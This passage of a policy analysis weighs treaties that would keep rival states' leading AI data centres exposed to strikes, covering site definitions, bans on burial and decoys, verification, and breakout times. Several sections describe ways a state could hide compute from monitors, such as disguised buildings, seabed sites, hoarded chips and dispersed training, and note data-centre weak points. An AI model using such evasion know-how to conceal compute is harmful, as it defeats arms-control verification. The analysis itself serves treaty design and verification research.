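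The ten linked sites could probably do the work of one campus. Epoch AI sketched a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each site would process its share of the data, and the sites would combine their results before updating the model. Splitting the work this way would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

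Dispersal would also make the project much harder to stop. The attacker with a 66 per cent chance of disabling all four campuses would have only a 35 per cent chance of disabling all ten sites. The owner could probably continue more slowly at whatever sites survived.

Epoch AI's design needs links of six petabits a second, 240,000 times the MIRI draft's limit of 25 gigabits, so even a much higher limit would catch it. The limit would have to be higher, because cloud companies probably connect many ordinary sites at speeds well above it. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents with methods that need little communication. It warns that if such methods keep improving, within a decade outsiders might be unable to detect leading training runs physically. It also cites the internet-governance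 scholar Milton Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of small unmonitored clusters, or lowering their maximum size, which would require more intrusive tracking. Both remedies are meant for clusters small enough to escape notice. Eighty-megawatt sites are large enough to find, so a treaty could count all of a developer's large sites together, whether or not fast links connected them. But if the treaty also capped the number of sites per project, Google might be in violation as soon as it took effect, because it has more than a dozen large sites in Epoch AI's data.

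None of the definitions covers the mine, although it is already underground and its owner might later bring in more power. A treaty could set a lower threshold for buried sites, perhaps 10 megawatts, and let existing ones continue at their present size. Hendrycks and colleagues think that cooling a giant computer underground is much harder than cooling a small one, and that expanding a buried site tenfold would be prohibitively difficult. If they are right, small underground sites are the most likely to appear but would not easily grow into leading projects.

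An agreement should probably leave out chip factories. An attack on one would limit a rival's future growth but would not stop a project that already had its chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the destruction of chip supply chains among the more extreme forms of sabotage. Requiring states to leave their factories undefended would also bring Taiwan into the negotiations.

Power stations are harder to leave out, because Hendrycks and colleagues put strikes on them and on data centres on the same rung of the escalation ladder. Gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi help to power Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. If the treaty covered only the campus, the owner could bury or defend such generators. A reasonable rule would cover generators that mainly serve a covered site and exclude stations that also supply homes and hospitals.

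A treaty would probably have to combine several of these definitions. It could cover any site above either the power or the computing line, add linked sites together, ignore claims about what a site is used for, and apply the lower threshold to underground sites.

### Precautions with ordinary reasons

Many measures that would help a data centre survive an attack also protect it against storms, fires and faults. A useful test is whether an owner with no fear of missiles would still pay for them. Such an owner clearly would pay for flood walls, backup generators and guards, but usually wouldn't pay to bury a campus under forty metres of rock. The treaty should list physical limits rather than rely on this test, because the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar showed how long governments can argue about what a facility is for.

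Some precautions are hard to classify even with this test. According to Brookings, water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage in the Iranian strikes on Amazon's facilities. Better drainage would be a sensible precaution against ordinary fires, but it would also make the next strike less effective. Banning it would be unreasonable, and the extra protection would be small.

On-site power gives a data centre more protection, but it also has a commercial purpose. Brookings reports that American developers are building dedicated power plants beside data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection. A treaty could allow these plants but forbid owners from burying them or surrounding them with air defences.

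Companies may also disperse compute for commercial reasons, such as access to power. According to Epoch AI, US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, and to spread out when they need more than about ten gigawatts. A strict limit on dispersal would therefore have little effect at first but might later constrain the whole industry.

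Companies also keep duplicate sites so that one can take over if another fails. If the second site has enough chips to run the project, the treaty should count it towards any limit on dispersal. A copy of the model's weights needs only a small storage site, which a threshold based on computing power would not cover. An attack on an exposed campus could therefore stop the training and destroy the machines without erasing the model.

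### Rules against defeating a strike

A rule on burial should limit the amount of rock, soil or concrete above and around the chips. A limit on the depth of digging would miss a hall inside a mountain that workers could enter at ground level, or a surface building covered with earth. The treaty could allow up to one metre of cover and forbid chips below ground. Owners could still put water tanks and pumps in a basement.

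A more permissive rule would let owners bury their chips if the cooling and power equipment stayed on the surface. This might satisfy companies with commercial reasons to build underground. A rival could still interrupt a project because, as Brookings notes, disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take large clusters offline. But the chips would survive, and the owner could restart them after replacing the damaged equipment, perhaps from spares.

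An agreement could set a clear limit on blast resistance by capping roof thickness. Thirty centimetres of concrete might stop a small drone but not a heavy missile, so a cap at that level could leave owners some protection against weaker attackers. Inspectors or satellites would have to measure the roof during construction, because blast resistance is difficult to judge from satellite images once a building is finished. Limiting buildings to the strength required by local building codes would not work, because each government could rewrite its own codes.

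The treaty could ban air-defence launchers within range of a covered site. If a launcher could protect everything within 40 kilometres, the ban would cover about 5,000 square kilometres, roughly three times the area of Greater London. Around Colossus 2, that area would include Memphis. Moving campuses to remote areas would keep cities out of the banned area but might also make an attack more tempting.

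A cap on interceptors, like the one in the ABM Treaty, would be easier to accept near cities. If each site could have ten interceptors and each stopped one missile, a rival would need at least eleven missiles to hit the site, which a major power could easily launch. Mobile launchers and nationwide missile defences could still undermine the cap.

Decoys have almost no ordinary purpose. If a campus had four convincing imitations, a rival guessing among the five sites would have a 20 per cent chance of choosing the real one, and a strike on an imitation could start a war without stopping the project. But a half-finished data centre can look like a decoy. At Horinger, Epoch AI saw that one building had its cooling towers installed before it judged the building to be fully operating. A treaty could ban imitation cooling plants and false heat sources, and require owners to declare when they expected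 each empty building to start operating.

### Whose obligation a site abroad would be

The Brookings paper of August 2026 examines the risks of building leading AI data centres overseas, citing the agreements that President Trump announced in May 2025 for such sites in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. G42 owns the Stargate campus in the Emirates, which OpenAI is to use. Epoch AI projected that the campus would reach about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and two million in 2028, although the Emirati redesign may change these figures.

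If a treaty between the United States and China covered only their own territory, either could put its leading project in a bunker in a friendly country. If it covered their companies' sites wherever they were, the United States would be making promises about sites it might not control. Brookings notes that host governments may have the legal power to make companies change their operations, and Lawfare points out that American regulators lack jurisdiction over data centres abroad. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could bury or defend an American company's site there without breaking any promise of its own.

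Washington has power over American companies and chip exports, so it could promise to stop its companies from using a covered site if the host buried or defended it. But the chips would remain, and the host might let someone else use them. Brookings also warns that dependence on sites abroad would be costly to undo, so the United States might hesitate to enforce its promise. The host could sign a protocol to the treaty instead, but it would probably want something in return for leaving part of its territory exposed.

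A strike on the Emirati campus would be an attack on Emirati territory, whoever owned the chips. It could also destroy equipment that OpenAI depended on and kill Americans who worked there. The Emirati and US governments might both feel entitled to respond, or each might wait for the other. An attacker that expected them to hesitate might see a site abroad as less risky to strike than one in Indiana.

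A promise to defend the host could remove that temptation. Brookings expects that concentrating important computing abroad could lead to new American commitments to protect it. But the United States could not promise the Emirates air defences over the campus while promising China to leave it undefended, so its commitment to the host would have to rely on the threat of retaliation.

The two powers could avoid much of this trouble by keeping their leading projects at home. Data centres that serve users benefit from being near them, while training depends much less on location, according to Brookings. A cap on computing capacity at each site abroad would be easier to apply than a ban on training there. The cap would be unpopular with companies that had gone overseas for power or investment, and with governments that had courted them.

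### When civilians and soldiers share a site

Brookings reports that Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guard targeted Amazon's facility in Bahrain because the facility supported American military and intelligence operations. Help Net Security attributes the damage there to debris from a downed drone. Both accounts could be true if the drone was heading for the facility, but the military explanation may also have been an excuse made afterwards. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the facility supported military operations, because military and civilian software can run on identical machines.

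According to a Defense.info commentary, shared facilities become a liability once they contribute meaningfully to military activity. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A covered campus that also helped run military operations would give a rival another justification for an attack.

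A treaty that keeps the computing for retaliatory forces off covered campuses could also ban using those campuses to direct other military operations. A ban on all military customers would be harder to enforce, and running an army's payroll on a commercial cloud poses little danger.

The bunker each side kept for military computing could be small. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, 20 megawatts would hold about 23,500 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of that campus's capacity. Work that takes Colossus 2 three months would take the bunker about twelve years. The rival would still want evidence that the bunker stayed within 20 megawatts, but its owner would have good military reasons to keep inspectors out.

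## Whether exposure is easier to verify than AI development

Governments could check much of an exposure limit from outside the buildings. For example, a rival might check the 20-megawatt cap on a military bunker by metering its power lines and watching for the exhaust of hidden generators. To check a limit on AI development, such as the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would also have to know what the chips were being used for. Both kinds of agreement depend on finding any large site that a state has not declared, which is difficult.

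### Checking a declared site

Digging is hard to hide at the scale of a leading project. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate that a 10-megawatt data centre occupies about 2,000 square metres. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site would need 20,000 square metres. If the hall were ten metres high, the builders would have to remove 200,000 cubic metres of rock, or 10,000 truckloads of 20 cubic metres each. Denser equipment would reduce that volume, and access tunnels would increase it. Satellite images could show the trucks and the waste rock, unless the owner started with an existing mine and dumped the rock inside it. For such cases, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points to the geophysical methods that governments already use to detect underground construction.

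A buried data centre also has to release its heat, usually at the surface. Infrared satellites could help show whether a site is running, because a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. Analysts could also compare a site's cooling plant with its declared power to check for hidden halls. But judging by Epoch AI's figures, even a good estimate from satellite images may be wrong by a factor of 1.4, so an analyst might miss 200 extra megawatts at a site that declared 500. Meters on the power lines and generators would be much more accurate if nobody tampered with them.

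Construction records could reveal what satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant's plans with the actual building. Similar checks at a data centre could uncover hidden rooms. Suppliers' records would also help, because data centres use many specialised parts besides chips. But mobile air defences would still be hard to police.

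None of these checks requires anyone to examine an AI model. Verifying a limit on AI development requires much closer access, and satellites are unlikely even to distinguish an AI data centre from another kind. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient, inspectors at first have continuing access to the chips. Cameras watch for tampering, and instruments measure the power and network traffic outside the chips. Inspectors also rerun some of a developer's declared work to check that they get the same result. Unless engineers find a way to do this privately, inspectors would need the developer's code and data.

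A complete shutdown would be much easier to verify. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its operator could cut the power, and outsiders could then check that the site was drawing almost no electricity and needed almost no cooling. The proposed halt needs so much access largely because it would let people keep using today's AI.

### Searching for undeclared sites

To find an undeclared site, monitors have to pick it out from ordinary buildings, which becomes harder as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs disappear:

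| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

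A state could make a 10-megawatt cluster less conspicuous by putting it in a very large building, where cooling towers are more common. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. A state might disguise a bigger cluster as a cryptocurrency mine, which draws a similarly steady load. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

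Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. A submarine cable could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts required, and the sea would cool the chips. Repairs would be the main problem. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,384 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians have to fix many such faults by hand, so an underwater cluster would need a large number of spare chips and connections.

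Satellites probably could not detect the heat of a working underwater site except in shallow, calm water. The site would be easiest to find during construction, when shipyards were making the pressure vessels and one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships was laying the power cable. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to hide its chips underground or in a disguised industrial building.

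Because physical searches leave these gaps, both kinds of limit need an inventory of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Even when investigators know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is.

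New chips are easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced ones and only three firms make the fast memory they need. If monitors tracked every new chip to a declared site, they would have to search for old ones only once, when the agreement began. The hidden stock would also become a smaller share of the world's chips. A million hidden chips would be 5 per cent of a world total of 20 million, but only about 0.6 per cent after three years if that total doubled every year. But better training methods would let the hidden chips do more.

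### When inspection helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter a state from cheating. But if it reveals too much, the other side may prefer to use the information in an attack or an arms race. Sometimes any monitoring that would deter cheating also reveals too much.

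How much monitoring an agreement needs depends partly on how fast a state can cheat. In a simplified version of their model, let λ be the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance of detecting it if it has not yet succeeded. The cheating costs k, and success is worth G more than being caught. The cheat also loses the benefits of the agreement, worth S, whether it succeeds or is caught. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

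[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

If S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2, the chance of detection must be at least one in three when λ is 0.1 and at least seven in eight when λ is 0.2. Large bunkers take years to build, so satellites may provide enough warning. A forbidden training run could finish much sooner, so it would need closer monitoring.

States have found it easiest to agree on limits they could check by themselves. Between the world wars, spies and newspapers could follow the construction of battleships, so the naval treaties did not include inspections. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how weak its defences were.

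Iraq's dispute with the United States shows how badly inspections can go wrong. To confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. An AI power that kept inspectors out might likewise be protecting the weak points of a campus rather than hiding a secret bunker.

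Careful design can limit what verification reveals. In negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors narrower access. The Americans also devised a factory sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Similarly, a meter that recorded only a data centre's total power use would indicate the size of the site but reveal little about the model inside.

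An exposure limit differs from these cases because the parties agree to remain vulnerable. Satellites already provide targeting information on the largest campuses, so a list of declared sites would add little. Inspectors inside a campus would learn much more, such as which pump or transformer to disable and how the guards worked. The treaty could therefore restrict inspectors to the roof, the basement and the meters.

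Coe and Vaynman also suggest that a third-party monitor that both sides trusted could report only whether a state was complying. This might keep the details of a site's interior secret, but not its location, which the rival must know to be able to attack the site.

### Whether an exposure limit escapes the "dead zone"

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how civilian uses of a technology affect this trade-off. It rates 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But states could accept inspections of nuclear plants because the plants are fairly isolated and reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

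Arms control falls into what they call a "dead zone" when a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. Inspectors would need close access to tell them apart, but that access would expose too many other secrets. They put five technologies in this zone, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. The only agreement they found on any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

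Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also place AI in the dead zone. Military and civilian AI can be almost identical, and inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA.

An exposure limit partly escapes the dead zone because it doesn't require anyone to separate military from civilian AI. A ban on covering chips with more than a metre of rock would apply to military and civilian chips alike. Data centres would still contain many secrets, but inspectors would seldom need to see them. The limit resembles agreements on warships in this respect. Warships were widely used but easy to recognise, and states managed to limit them by relying on their own intelligence or restricting inspectors' access.

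Searching for hidden sites might take inspectors into factories, warehouses and military bases, where they could learn about much more than computing. An exposure limit could reduce these visits by exempting small clusters, but a large military base might still have room for one large enough to matter.

The history of missiles is also awkward for supporters of exposure, because hardening made arms control easier. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space rockets used similar launch pads above ground. The superpowers then began to put their missiles in hardened silos while space rockets stayed on the surface, so analysts could tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making the 1972 missile limits possible, but Vaynman and Volpe think the move to silos mattered independently.

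Burial could similarly distinguish military AI from commercial AI if armed forces buried their data centres and companies did not. A complete ban on burial would remove that signal, but allowing each side one small military bunker would preserve it. In the later collection, Vaynman and Volpe themselves propose that leading states and companies keep military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware and isolated networks.

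### Knowing when to act

Even a complete list of sites would not show when to act because, as Arnold argues, counts of chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. The United States might see China buying chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and respond too late.

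Arnold gives several other reasons for doubt. Progress may come too suddenly for intelligence agencies to interpret, and many laboratories may contribute to it. States may spread false information to make themselves look less advanced. Spying meant to monitor progress may look like an attempt to steal the technology, which could worsen the rivalry.

Arnold's main example, the surprise over DeepSeek in January 2025, is good evidence that data centres can be a poor guide to progress. But it is weaker evidence that a company could pull far ahead unnoticed, since the surprise was mostly about how cheaply DeepSeek had caught up. In their chapter, Vaynman and Volpe are more hopeful than Arnold about commercial AI. They expect companies to publicise breakthroughs because they have strong economic reasons to, but warn that this open commercial work could provide cover for military projects.

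Even a fairly reliable warning sign could mislead a rival. Suppose 5 per cent of leading projects are close to a decisive breakthrough, and a sign such as a sudden transfer of chips from customers to research appears in 80 per cent of those projects and 10 per cent of the others. A project that shows the sign then has about a 30 per cent chance of being close to a breakthrough (0.04 ÷ 0.135). If the rival attacked every project that showed the sign, about seven in ten of its targets would not be close to a breakthrough, and it would still miss one in five of the projects that were. A source inside the laboratory might improve these odds, but better photographs of the site would hardly change them.

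A halt gives governments a clearer rule for when to respond, because any training run above the limit is a breach. They would not have to judge whether the project was about to succeed. An exposure limit does not restrict training, so it provides no such rule.

### How the two limits compare

Suppose monitors fail to find a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

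| | Exposure limit | Halt on advanced AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Access to declared sites | Satellites, power meters and occasional checks of roofs and basements | Continuing access to chips, with cameras, network measurements and reruns of declared work |
| Access needed to find hidden sites | Chip records and inspections of suspicious large sites | The same, but extending to much smaller sites |
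| Secrets revealed | Locations, power use and some weak points | These, and possibly code, training data and customers' work |
| Immediate result of missing the cluster | About a tenth of the largest campus's capacity is out of the rival's reach | The owner can pass the draft's 10²⁴-operation limit in just under three hours |

Passing that cautious limit would not by itself produce superintelligence. But in a year the hidden cluster could perform more than 3,000 times as much computation as the limit allows, while everyone who obeyed the halt made no progress. Under an exposure limit, both countries' main campuses would keep running, and the largest could do the hidden cluster's year of computation in about five weeks, so the hidden cluster would give its owner much less of a lead.

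A hidden cluster would become more valuable after an attack. If the owner had saved a copy of the model there, the project could continue at about a tenth of its former speed. Ten such clusters could together match the largest campus if fast networks joined them, and the million or so untraced chips would be almost enough to fill them. But ten sites are harder to hide than one. If monitors had only a 20 per cent chance of finding each site, and the searches were independent, they would have about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing all ten.

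## How fast a state could bury, disperse or hide its compute

Finding a forbidden bunker or cluster helps a rival only if there is still time to respond. That depends on the breakout time, which runs from a state's decision to abandon exposure until a strike could no longer stop its project, and on how much of that time passes before the rival notices. If B is the breakout time and D is the delay before detection, both counted from the decision, the rival's warning time is

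W = B − D.

An exposure limit deters a breakout only if W is longer than R, the time the rival needs to decide and act. A missile strike takes hours, but a government may first need months to check the evidence, consult allies and try diplomacy.

Suppose a state needs 36 months to bury its main campus and its rival notices after 9. The rival then has 27 months' warning, which is ample time to prepare a strike and probably enough for several rounds of protest, though the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted nearly seven years. Now suppose the state instead spreads the project across data centres it already owns, which takes two weeks, and the rival discovers this two months after the move began. The warning time is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 months, meaning that the rival finds out about six weeks after the dispersal is complete.

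A state that wants to protect its AI project from attack will probably choose the method that gives other states the least warning. A ban on bunkers therefore adds little if the state could protect the same project by moving its software.

### Burying a campus

Nobody appears to have buried a campus anywhere near the size of today's largest, so estimates of how long it would take are partly guesswork. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate three to five times the normal construction time, but do not show how they reached that figure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the normal time from project approval to running chips at about 24 months in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. Together, these estimates would imply six to ten years to build underground in the United States. Larry Hall, who owns a bunker business in Kansas, gave Jones a shorter estimate of more than three years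 for an underground data centre, compared with one and a half to three years above ground.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to show that fortifying a project is futile, while Hall sells bunkers, so each has a reason to favor a particular answer. They also probably have different buildings in mind, since most of Hall's clients want something smaller than a city block and Hendrycks and colleagues are writing about the world's largest supercomputer. For a leading project, 36 months is probably near the short end. If burial took six years and the rival still noticed after nine months, it would have 63 months' warning.

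However, a state might not need to finish the whole bunker before using it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its Abilene site in 13 months and kept building. If the first buried halls opened after 24 months and were large enough to carry on the project, the warning time in the original example would fall from 27 months to 15.

Cost is unlikely to stop a state from burying its compute. Hall puts the cost of new underground space at more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the cost above ground. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the 636-megawatt campus in Georgia cost $24.1 billion. At 2,000 square metres for every 10 megawatts, the ratio used earlier for excavation, the campus would need about 1.4 million square feet. Building it underground would add roughly $1.4 billion at Hall's prices, or 6 per cent of the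 total, because most of the money went on chips and other equipment. However, Hall's prices are for much smaller bunkers and don't include power or cooling.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay also lowers the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American data centre by about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent. A company would find that loss hard to justify, but a government that feared an attack might accept it.

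The engineering problems are harder to solve with money. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* notes that cool ground helps small data bunkers. A large campus would soon heat the ground too much for this to work. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and one gigawatt is enough to warm nearly two million cubic metres of rock by 20°C in a day. The owner would have to carry that heat to the surface through pipes and shafts, which a rival could bomb.

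Power poses a similar problem. According to Hall, existing bunkers draw on sources such as diesel tanks, wind turbines, batteries and nuclear reactors, and could operate for at least a few years after a disaster. That is plausible for a few megawatts. A gigawatt campus would burn about six million litres of diesel a day, so it would need either power stations inside the mountain or exposed lines from outside. A state that has finished digging has not fully broken out if a strike on the pipes or power lines could still halt the project for months.

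A bunker is also hard to enlarge. If the record for power at a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would grow about twelvefold in 36 months (2^3.6). A bunker that took that long to build and was designed to match today's largest campus would open with about a twelfth of the power of the largest campus at that time. Installing the newest chips at the end would not close the gap, because other sites could install them too. To keep up, a state would have to plan a far larger bunker from the start, which would make the work easier for its rival to notice.

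The rival could use the warning time for measures short of a missile strike. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could sabotage the site during construction or threaten assets unrelated to AI.

### Spreading a project across several sites

Dispersal can be much faster if the data centres already exist. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* defines distributed training (2025) as training across distant pools of compute that one central body coordinates, which is how a state would probably do it. As in Epoch AI's plan for a run across 23 sites, each site can train its own copy of the model on a share of the data, and the sites then average the changes they have made. With M sites, if site m has changed the model by Δₘ, the shared change is

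(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.

Sites that train a model together need faster links the more often they exchange changes to its weights. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, each change takes one byte to send, and the link between two sites carries 100 gigabits a second. Sending one set of changes then takes 80 seconds. If a training step takes 5 seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, they spend 94 per cent of their time waiting (80 ÷ 85). If they exchange changes every 100 steps, they wait 80 seconds for every 500 seconds of training, or 14 per cent of the time. They could avoid most of that wait by continuing to train while the changes are in transit.

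With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), its developers could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. But the copies diverge as they train separately, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Eight sites need about 1.5 times as much computation as one to get the same result, so a run that took 100 days on one campus would take about 150 on eight sites with the same total number of chips. A rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one.

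Google has since tested a version that can keep training when a site fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that it trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Existing connections between data centres can provide that, so a state would not need to lay new cables that a rival could see. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. In separate tests, models trained this way scored 64.1 per cent on average, and conventionally trained models scored 64.4 per cent.

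*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes how training can continue when chips fail. Each group of chips trains without waiting for the others, and a central synchroniser combines the updates it has received once enough groups have sent theirs. A group that drops out can catch up later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, chips divided into 16 groups spent 86 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 per cent for a single group that could shrink to work around failures.

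The design is meant to cope with broken chips, but it should also help a project survive bombing. If four equal sites shared a project and a rival destroyed one, the others could continue at about three-quarters of the original speed. A rival might target the synchroniser instead, though the owner could presumably keep a spare elsewhere. The evidence for resilience at the largest scale is weak, because the researchers simulated millions of chips but used only thousands of real ones.

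Since Llama 4, Meta has trained models on more than 100,000 chips spread across several buildings, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). These buildings appear to be at most tens of kilometres apart. Meta now wants to link regions more than 200 kilometres apart, where the connections may have an eighth or less of the capacity available inside a building. To simulate such distances, its engineers sent data through up to 500 kilometres of spooled fibre.

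Meta's arrangement helps it find enough power but might not help it survive an attack. Its production runs divide the model's weights among the buildings instead of keeping a full copy in each, so losing one building would probably stop the run until engineers restarted it from a saved copy. Meta could keep a full copy in each building, a variation Li and colleagues also consider.

Other companies report runs over longer distances but give less detail. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres that Epoch AI says were 1,000 kilometres apart. *Multicluster training*, a reference page, records that Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites and that OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. OpenAI also says it trains frontier models at Abilene and at Microsoft's Fairwater sites, though this doesn't show that any single run used both.

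Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to operate as one system, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites" supporting one job. The Atlanta campus alone had an estimated 769,000 H100-equivalents in July 2026. If the link works as described, a treaty that confined each leading project to one campus would require Microsoft to give up its existing ability to run a job across campuses.

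Distance still delays communication between dispersed sites. A signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fibre, compared with less than a tenth of a millisecond for nearly all traffic between Meta's buildings. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* described networks between regions as "(almost) here" but warned that better optical equipment cannot remove the delay.

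A state with several large, linked campuses could perhaps disperse a project in weeks, while a state with only one would have to build more. If construction took the usual 24 months and a rival noticed after nine, it would have 15 months' warning. An exposure limit would have to restrict the number of large sites a developer could link, because once the developer had moved a project between them, it would be too late for a rival to respond.

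Using many small sites would be less efficient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that training over ordinary internet links costs about three times as much as training in one place, and that efficiency falls further as projects grow. According to Epoch AI, the largest models that volunteers and small companies had trained this way by the end of 2025 used about a thousandth as much computation as the leading models. Epoch AI expects these groups to remain behind for the rest of the decade, mainly because they cannot gather enough chips. That limit would probably matter less to a government, which could buy the chips or take them from its own companies.

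### Hoarded chips and old tunnels

A state could prepare for a breakout years ahead by storing chips it had not declared. Chips in a warehouse use no power and give off no heat, so the warehouse need not look like a data centre. But hoarding is expensive. Based on Fairwater Atlanta's average cost, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $3.1 billion, including the building and power equipment. The state would also give up the roughly $160 million a month that such a cluster could earn if run openly, at the prices Phillips-Robins and colleagues use.

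Stored chips also become less energy-efficient relative to new ones. If compute per megawatt kept doubling every 23 months, chips that spent four years in a warehouse would need about four times as much power as new ones to do the same work. The longer a state stores chips, the larger the power supply and cooling plant it must hide to match new chips once it switches them on.

The remaining breakout time depends mostly on whether the state already has a suitable building. If it had to construct a new data centre, its rival might have more than a year's warning. If it already had a large powered building, such as a cryptocurrency mine, installing the chips might take only three months, and a rival that noticed after two months would have one month left before the installation was finished.

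Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argued in March 2025 that large secret data centres were unlikely because of their cost and the shortage of sites and chips. Even a project divided among several data centres would need buildings too large to keep secret. The argument about cost and scarcity is more convincing for companies than for a government, which can requisition land and does not have to make a profit.

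Existing tunnels would let a state skip the digging, which is usually the slowest and most visible part of burial. Companies have already put data centres in abandoned mines, limestone caverns and mountain caves, according to BeBeez. But *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) calls data bunkers a specialised niche and an expensive solution. The cheapest facility Hall's company has priced was a $45 million conversion of an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker. That is about $830 per square foot, less than half his price for new construction.

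The bunker would hold very little of a leading project's compute. Only four of its 15 floors were for data, and three of those were reserved for later expansion. If all the floors are the same size, those four have room for about 7 megawatts at the ratio used above, or roughly 8,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1 per cent of Fairwater Atlanta's capacity.

A government with a much larger tunnel complex could move its compute underground faster. If the conversion took 12 months and its rival noticed the new power lines and cooling equipment after nine, the rival would have three months' warning instead of 27. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring each side to declare its large existing tunnels when the treaty took effect, but armed forces would be reluctant to reveal them.

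### Once the model is copied

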